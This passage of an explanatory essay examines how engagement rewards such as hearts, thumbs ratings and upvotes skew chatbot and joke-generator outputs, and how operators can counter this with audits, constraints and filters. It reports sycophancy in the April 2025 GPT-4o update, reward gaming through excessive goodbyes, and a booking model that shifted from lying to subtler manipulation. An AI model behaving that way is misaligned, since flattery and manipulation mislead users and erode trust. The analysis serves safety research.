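Chai's experiment did not retrain the generator on the selected replies. Irvine and colleagues planned to do so later, alternating between training the generator and the evaluator on the latest conversations, which would have created a closed loop.

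### Hearts as a reward

Meta has published more about side effects in a study of its chatbot, Meta AI. Users can press on a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about one reply in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an evaluator on a million replies to predict hearts. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the following week.

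This was not a single-objective pipeline. The researchers trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters using separate evaluators for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They then added the heart evaluator at different weights and tested the results on real users:

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
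| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase amounts to 280 more hearts per million replies. The p-value of 0.034 overstates the certainty of the 9.7% increase, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though many users probably sent several.

The word "bye" appears in the table because the model learned to say goodbye too often. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish and the model with the strongest heart reward said goodbye again and again. Chai's labels would have discouraged goodbyes, because they counted the last replies in a conversation as failures. Two signals that both seem to measure whether people like a chatbot can therefore reward opposite behaviour.

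Han and colleagues found that the heart evaluator sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since people seldom reward a chatbot for turning them down. More generally, scores for hearts and safety were negatively correlated. An evaluator trained on real users' approval thus appears to have favored some unsafe replies, though the paper doesn't report by how much. The finding is more credible because Meta had little reason to invent a problem with its own system.

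The researchers tried using a safety classifier to remove such examples from the evaluator's training data, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained on hearts, though the researchers claim in the paper's introduction that the method maintains helpfulness and safety.

It is hard to tell how much of the fall in safety came from rewarding hearts. Safety fell by about the same amount at both weights, but a direct effect should have grown when the researchers tripled the weight. Adding any reward also leaves less room to improve on the existing ones. The safety scores came from another model, not from people harmed by a reply. Because that model was trained on examples of clearly unsafe responses, it might not detect a chatbot that encourages an unhealthy friendship. Hearts increased most in role-play,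 relationship support and companionship, where this problem is most likely.

The heart evaluator was also poor at telling true replies from false ones. It would therefore have done little to discourage false replies, though it didn't necessarily prefer them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

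The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user ratings can favour agreeable replies.

Adding a new reward can weaken the old ones even if their weights stay the same. In Meta's heart experiment, helpfulness and safety kept their weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but when the researchers added hearts with a weight of 0.3, the two older rewards' share of the total weight fell from 100% to 77%.

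OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no measurements that separate the effects of the different changes. The rollback doesn't separate them either, because it restored the whole previous model. Thumbs ratings probably contributed to the problem, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell by how much, or whether they would have caused it alone. OpenAI also doesn't report what share of replies were sycophantic before or after the update. Still, its decision to withdraw a model that early users had liked is good evidence that the model's behaviour really changed.

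Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its other tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, mainly because users had responded well.

User tests are a poor safeguard here because they measure much the same thing as the reward. If people give more thumbs up to flattery, training will produce more flattery and the test will record an improvement. Chai's tests of conversation length and Meta's tests of clicks have the same problem. They can confirm that a system has become better at prolonging conversations or getting clicks, but not that these are worthwhile goals.

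OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier post about the rollback, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether this helps depends on how a company measures satisfaction. Chai and Meta both looked at whether users came back, but users may also return because they have come to depend on a chatbot's flattery.

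## Ways to keep engagement scoring from favouring harm

An operator can keep scoring text by engagement while changing the evaluator, the selection rule or the generator. Each change has drawbacks, and most of the evidence concerns a single stage of the pipeline.

### Testing the evaluator with matched pairs

An auditor can measure the scoring advantage directly by writing two versions of a joke that differ only in the harmful element, scoring both with the evaluator and subtracting one score from the other. In the pilot example, "my wife" becomes "my husband", who can land in fog but still can't park the car. This change removes the stereotype about women drivers and leaves the joke nearly the same.

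The evaluator might simply give higher scores to any joke containing the word "wife". To rule this out, the auditor makes the same swap in a harmless joke, such as the one about putting the seat upright before dinner, and calculates

advantage = [H(wife, parking) − H(husband, parking)] − [H(wife, seat) − H(husband, seat)]

If the word "wife" adds 0.05 to every joke, it adds 0.05 to both brackets and cancels out.

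One such comparison is weak evidence. If the result varies between jokes with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 400 comparisons has a standard error of 0.2/√400 = 0.01, which is small enough to detect an advantage of 0.03, the parking joke's margin. The auditor should also compare the highest scores in each group, because best-of-n selection depends on them. Asking readers to rate both versions would show whether the evaluator is reproducing their taste or making an error.

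Kim and colleagues have used identity swaps to test how language models react to jokes, so the method is practical. Writing the pairs takes the most effort. Some jokes aren't funny without the stereotype, and in those cases the version without it should score lower.

### Balanced training pairs and direct questions

If the audit finds an advantage, the developer can retrain the evaluator on similar pairs. A scorer that predicts votes would get the same target for both versions of a joke. A judge that compares two texts would see each pair twice, once with each version as the winner. If d is the judge's score for the harmful version minus its score for the harmless one, its average loss on the pair is

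L(d) = ½ log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + ½ log(1 + eᵈ)

This is smallest at d = 0, so the judge learns to score the two versions equally.

If readers prefer the stereotyped version, this training makes the evaluator worse at predicting votes, and the operator has to accept that. It may also damage other judgements. Lange's caption judge became much less accurate on human captions after training on examples of nonsense. An evaluator trained on pairs about wives and husbands may learn nothing about race or religion.

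Another option is to score text by readers' stated preferences instead of clicks. Milli and colleagues found less anger and hostility when they ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. Surveys are also harder to manipulate. Krishnan and Evans list strategic manipulation by users as a weakness of engagement signals, and a group that floods a joke with upvotes has much less influence on a survey of randomly chosen readers.

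But survey answers are scarce. For *CleanComedy*, Vikhorev, Galimzianova and colleagues (2024) collected five volunteer ratings for each of 2,000 jokes, while Weller and Seppi could download votes on more than 570,000. Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. The volunteers had to say whether a joke was "vulnerable or inappropriate", which people could interpret in different ways.

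### A weighted sum or a limit

At the selection step, the pipeline can use a harm detector's score M alongside the humour score H. A weighted sum picks the text with the highest H − w × M, where w sets the price of harm. A hard limit picks the text with the highest H among those with M below some value c. In this invented example, w is 0.5 and c is 0.3:

| Ending | Humour (H) | Harm (M) | H − 0.5 × M |
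|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.875 |
| Slightly rude | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.850 |
| Stereotyped | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.950 |

The stereotyped ending gets the highest weighted sum because its humour score outweighs its harm. The limit on harm excludes that ending, so the slightly rude one is selected instead.

Raising w to 0.6 would fix this case, but if the stereotyped ending had a humour score of 2.0, w would have to be about 1.3. A score that predicts the logarithm of upvotes has no fixed maximum, so a funny enough text can still score highest whatever the weight. But if H can only run from 0 to 1, a large weight works much like a limit.

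The limit has the opposite weakness, since it ignores all differences in harm below c. Without the stereotyped ending, the weighted sum would have picked the harmless ending over the slightly rude one. A limit also treats scores of 0.29 and 0.31 differently, although few detectors are that precise.

Sometimes no candidate passes the toxicity check, and the pipeline would then have to generate more candidates or publish nothing. How often this happens depends heavily on the choice of detector. Dogra and colleagues' prompted rater labelled 34.6% of the jokes toxic, while the trained classifier labelled 70.9% toxic. If toxicity were independent across the five endings for a set-up, all five would be toxic for 0.5% of set-ups on the rater's labels and 18% on the classifier's. The true figures are probably higher, because some set-ups lead to toxic endings more often than others.

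### Training under a limit

Developers can also build a limit into training. *Safe RLHF* (2023) is the usual starting point for language models. It trains one evaluator on people's judgements of which reply is more helpful and a second on their judgements of which is more harmful. The second evaluator's score is called the cost. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out the method, the generator then has to

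maximise E[r(x)] subject to E[c(x)] ≤ d

where r is the helpfulness score, c the cost and d the highest average cost allowed. A humour pipeline would use the humour score for r. The training works with a single combined quantity,

E[r(x) − λ(c(x) − d)]

and alternates between two steps. The first updates the generator to raise this quantity, and the second updates λ, the weight on harm. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, gives the second step as

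ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × J

J is a running estimate of the cost and is positive when harm is over the limit. The weight λ rises when J is positive and falls when J is negative, and α controls how fast it changes. For example, with λ = 1, α = 0.1 and J = 0.5, the weight rises to about 1.05.

For any given λ, this is still a weighted sum, but training finds the weight, so the developer doesn't have to guess it. In the earlier formula for training with a penalty b for moving away from the starting model, if harmful texts have a harm score of 1 and harmless texts a harm score of 0, training multiplies the odds of harmful text by exp((D − λ)/b), where D is the scoring advantage. If 10% of texts are harmful at the start, D is 0.1 and b is 0.05, a weight of about 0.137 brings the harmful share down to 5%. If the operator then switched to an evaluator for which D is 0.2, the harmful share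 would reach 28% with the old weight. An adjustable weight would rise to about 0.237 and keep the share at 5%.

This kind of limit applies to the average, so it is weaker than the limit in the three-ending example. If nine jokes in ten score 0.02 for harm and the tenth scores 0.95, the average is 0.113, which satisfies a limit of 0.15. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that researchers limit the average because a limit on every possible response is hard to enforce when training a neural network.

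*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that address this weakness. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs.

Other methods try to simplify training or reduce the computation it needs. The original method trains three models (two evaluators and the generator), which takes a lot of memory and computing power. SafeDPO, from 2025, pursues a similar goal with ordinary supervised learning, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes a fixed penalty. The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the generator unchanged and balances reward against harm while it writes. This should suit an operator who can't retrain the generator, though each request then takes more computation.

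*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that harm scores fell after Safe RLHF training of Alpaca-7B, a small language model, on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. However, those scores came from the project's own cost model, and training against a cost model should lower its scores whether or not people would see less harm. An independent detector or human raters would give stronger evidence. Humour may also be a harder case than helpfulness if some jokes are funny because of their harmful element.

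### Instructions and cleaner jokes

Instructing the generator to avoid harm is the easiest change, but it has a limited effect. In Dogra and colleagues' study, asking the model to avoid offence reduced stereotypes in its jokes but barely changed their toxicity. In El and Zou's experiment, most kinds of harm increased even though the researchers had told the models to stick to the source.

An instruction to avoid toxic content affects only what the generator writes, and the evaluator scores the results without it. In Dogra and colleagues' study, keeping only the jokes their rater called hilarious would raise toxicity by more than the instruction lowered it. If the operator then retrains the generator on those jokes, the generator may learn to ignore the instruction.

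A stronger measure is to clean the training data. Vikhorev and colleagues combined several joke collections in English and Russian, then removed duplicates and very short or very long jokes. They used toxicity classifiers to remove toxic jokes, and another classifier to remove political, racist and insulting ones. Finally, they grouped the remaining jokes by topic and dropped those about religion, funerals, bathrooms, officers, pregnancy, nations, disabilities and divorce. About 44,000 English and 41,000 Russian jokes remained.

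They trained Llama 3.1 8B on these jokes, then trained it further on the volunteers' humour ratings. At least three people rated each of 100 jokes from every source, scoring funniness from 1 to 5 and saying whether the joke was inappropriate:

| Source of jokes | Funniness, English | Inappropriate, English | Funniness, Russian | Inappropriate, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, unfiltered | 2.72 | 26.1% | 2.77 | 20.9% |
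| People, filtered | 2.96 | 11.4% | 2.84 | 11.4% |
| Llama trained on filtered jokes | 2.11 | 13.4% | 1.68 | 4.0% |
| Llama also trained on ratings | 2.02 | 15.4% | 1.74 | 3.3% |
| Standard Llama chat model | 2.65 | 4.0% | 2.07 | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.02 | 9.3% | 2.38 | 4.7% |

Filtering roughly halved the share of human jokes that raters found inappropriate, and the filtered jokes were rated slightly funnier. These gains in funniness could be due to chance, but with 100 jokes in each group, a loss of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely.

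The trained models were less successful. In English, Llama trained on the filtered jokes was less funny than the standard chat model and more often inappropriate. Training on clean jokes doesn't erase what a model learned earlier from the internet, and the chat model had also received general safety training.

Training on ratings made little difference. The two-point rise in inappropriate English jokes amounts to about six ratings in 300. The training formula may explain why the jokes didn't become funnier. For a joke with an average rating s, Vikhorev and colleagues set a target t = (s − 1)/4 and minimised

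−[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

where p is the probability that the model gives the joke. The probability of a whole joke is tiny. If it has 20 tokens with a probability of 10% each, p is 10⁻²⁰. The second term then has almost no effect, and the first makes every joke more likely in proportion to t. A joke rated 2 out of 5 gets a third of the encouragement of a joke rated 4, although the aim was to discourage unfunny jokes. If the researchers used an average probability per token instead, the problem would be smaller.

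An operator who retrains the generator repeatedly could use jokes like these as reference data to limit drift.

### Funny captions with low toxicity scores

*On the Wings of Imagination* (Shang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes HOMER, a cartoon-captioning system that gives the generator other ways to be surprising. HOMER is based on the theory that a joke combines two conflicting sets of expectations. One language model looks for such a conflict in the cartoon, such as gigantic coffee cups at an ordinary office meeting. A second uses a database of jokes to help build a chain of associations, such as coffee, milk and cow. A third writes the caption, in this case "HR says we can expense a cow now."

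Twenty people gave HOMER's captions an average rating of 3.54 out of 5 on one set of cartoons and 3.31 on another, compared with 3.16 and 2.56 for the best of six other methods. An appendix gives slightly different averages and mentions 12 raters. Each caption takes seven calls to a language model, whereas a single prompt takes one.

Shang and colleagues also ran the captions through Detoxify, the classifier that Pagan and colleagues used on social media posts. It gives separate scores for seven kinds of harm, such as insults and threats. The seven average scores added up to only 0.023 on the first set of cartoons and 0.015 on the second, while the posts in Pagan and colleagues' pool had an average toxicity of about 0.13.

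HOMER's low Detoxify scores suggest that captions can be funny without abusive language. They don't show that its method reduced toxicity, because Shang and colleagues report no Detoxify scores for the other methods, and captions for *New Yorker* cartoons tend to be mild anyway. HOMER also doesn't choose the funniest of many finished captions, so we can infer little from its results about what would happen if an operator added that step.

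The three figures are not comparable because HOMER's is an average classifier score, CleanComedy's is the share of "yes" answers from people, and Dogra and colleagues' is the share of jokes that at least one of two other detectors labelled toxic. An average of 0.02 could mean that every caption scored 0.02, or that 2% scored 1 and the rest scored 0. The detectors also measure different things. The parking joke relies on a stereotype but contains no swearing, threat or open insult, so Detoxify might give it a low score. A fair comparison would need the same detectors and human raters for all three sets of jokes, preferably written from the same prompts.

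### When the harm detector is wrong

Any limit or penalty gives the pipeline a second score to exploit. Suppose that 10% of the generator's texts are harmful and that the detector misses a fifth of them. Each candidate has a 2% chance of being harmful and passing the limit. The chance that at least one harmful text gets through is about 10% with five candidates and 64% with fifty. If the evaluator strongly favours harmful text, a harmful text that gets through will usually score highest.

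Retraining can make this worse because the generator learns from whatever passed the check. Williams and colleagues' booking model turned from lying to subtler manipulation, and a joke generator could similarly learn to avoid rude words but keep the insult.

After filtering human jokes with a toxicity classifier, Vikhorev and colleagues read the rest and found that many contained metaphorical insults of this kind, so they added the second classifier. It seems to have missed some too, since one of their examples from the later grouping by topic is an antisemitic joke about the Holocaust.

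The same filters also flagged jokes that few people would find harmful. The second classifier labelled a pun about Christmas dinner as political because it mentioned the EU and Turkey. Detoxify gave a Russian joke a toxicity score of 0.73, but a classifier built for Russian did not flag it. In the joke, someone going through a break-up asks whether the bugs in the other person's head had voted against them.

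Errors like these can affect some groups more than others. Vikhorev and colleagues report that, according to its developers, the Detoxify classifier tends to label swearing and insulting words as toxic whatever the speaker's tone or intention. Friends may insult each other affectionately, and some groups use words among themselves that would be abusive from an outsider. A detector that reads only the text can't distinguish these cases from abuse. It may also misread a dialect that was rare in its training data or unfamiliar to the people who labelled that data. Dogra and colleagues acknowledge that automated detectors often have cultural and linguistic biases.

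Suppose a detector wrongly rejects 5% of harmless jokes in standard English and 15% in a dialect. The average error rate could look acceptable if dialect jokes were a small part of the test set, but writers who use the dialect would have their harmless jokes rejected three times as often. An auditor can check for this by comparing the harm scores of matched pairs, in which the same harmless joke is written in both varieties. Speakers of the dialect should write or check the pairs, because a clumsy imitation could be offensive.

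### The comedians' objection

Some comedians think safety measures already remove too much. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Love and colleagues (2024) held workshops with twenty professional comedians who used AI in their work. Most found the models' material bland. They also said that safety filtering suppressed the perspectives of minority groups, which they described as a form of censorship.

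The complaint about minority perspectives fits what is known about filters. Vikhorev and colleagues dropped entire topics, including disabilities, pregnancy and religion. This removes jokes that mock disabled people, but also a disabled comedian's jokes about badly designed ramps. The average funniness of the remaining jokes doesn't measure whose jokes were removed.

The evidence that safety training makes models bland is less clear. The comedians judged the models as a whole, and a model may write dull jokes for reasons unrelated to safety. Vikhorev and colleagues' more recent ratings are mixed. In English, GPT-4o's jokes were rated the funniest of any group's, but almost none of the raters were native speakers. In Russian, its jokes were rated clearly less funny than the human ones.

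Vikhorev and colleagues suggest that Russian jokes from models trained on filtered data may have bored raters because they were less toxic. But the filtered human jokes scored highest for funniness in Russian, even though they included about half as many inappropriate jokes as the unfiltered human ones. This suggests that the models' weakness at humour mattered more than the lack of offensive material.

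A narrower filter might avoid some of the loss. Meaney and colleagues separated jokes that mocked a social group from jokes that only mentioned one, and an operator could limit only the first kind. This requires a detector that can identify a joke's target, or people from the group concerned to judge the difficult cases. Even these judges would disagree about some jokes, as the men and women in the HaHackathon study did.
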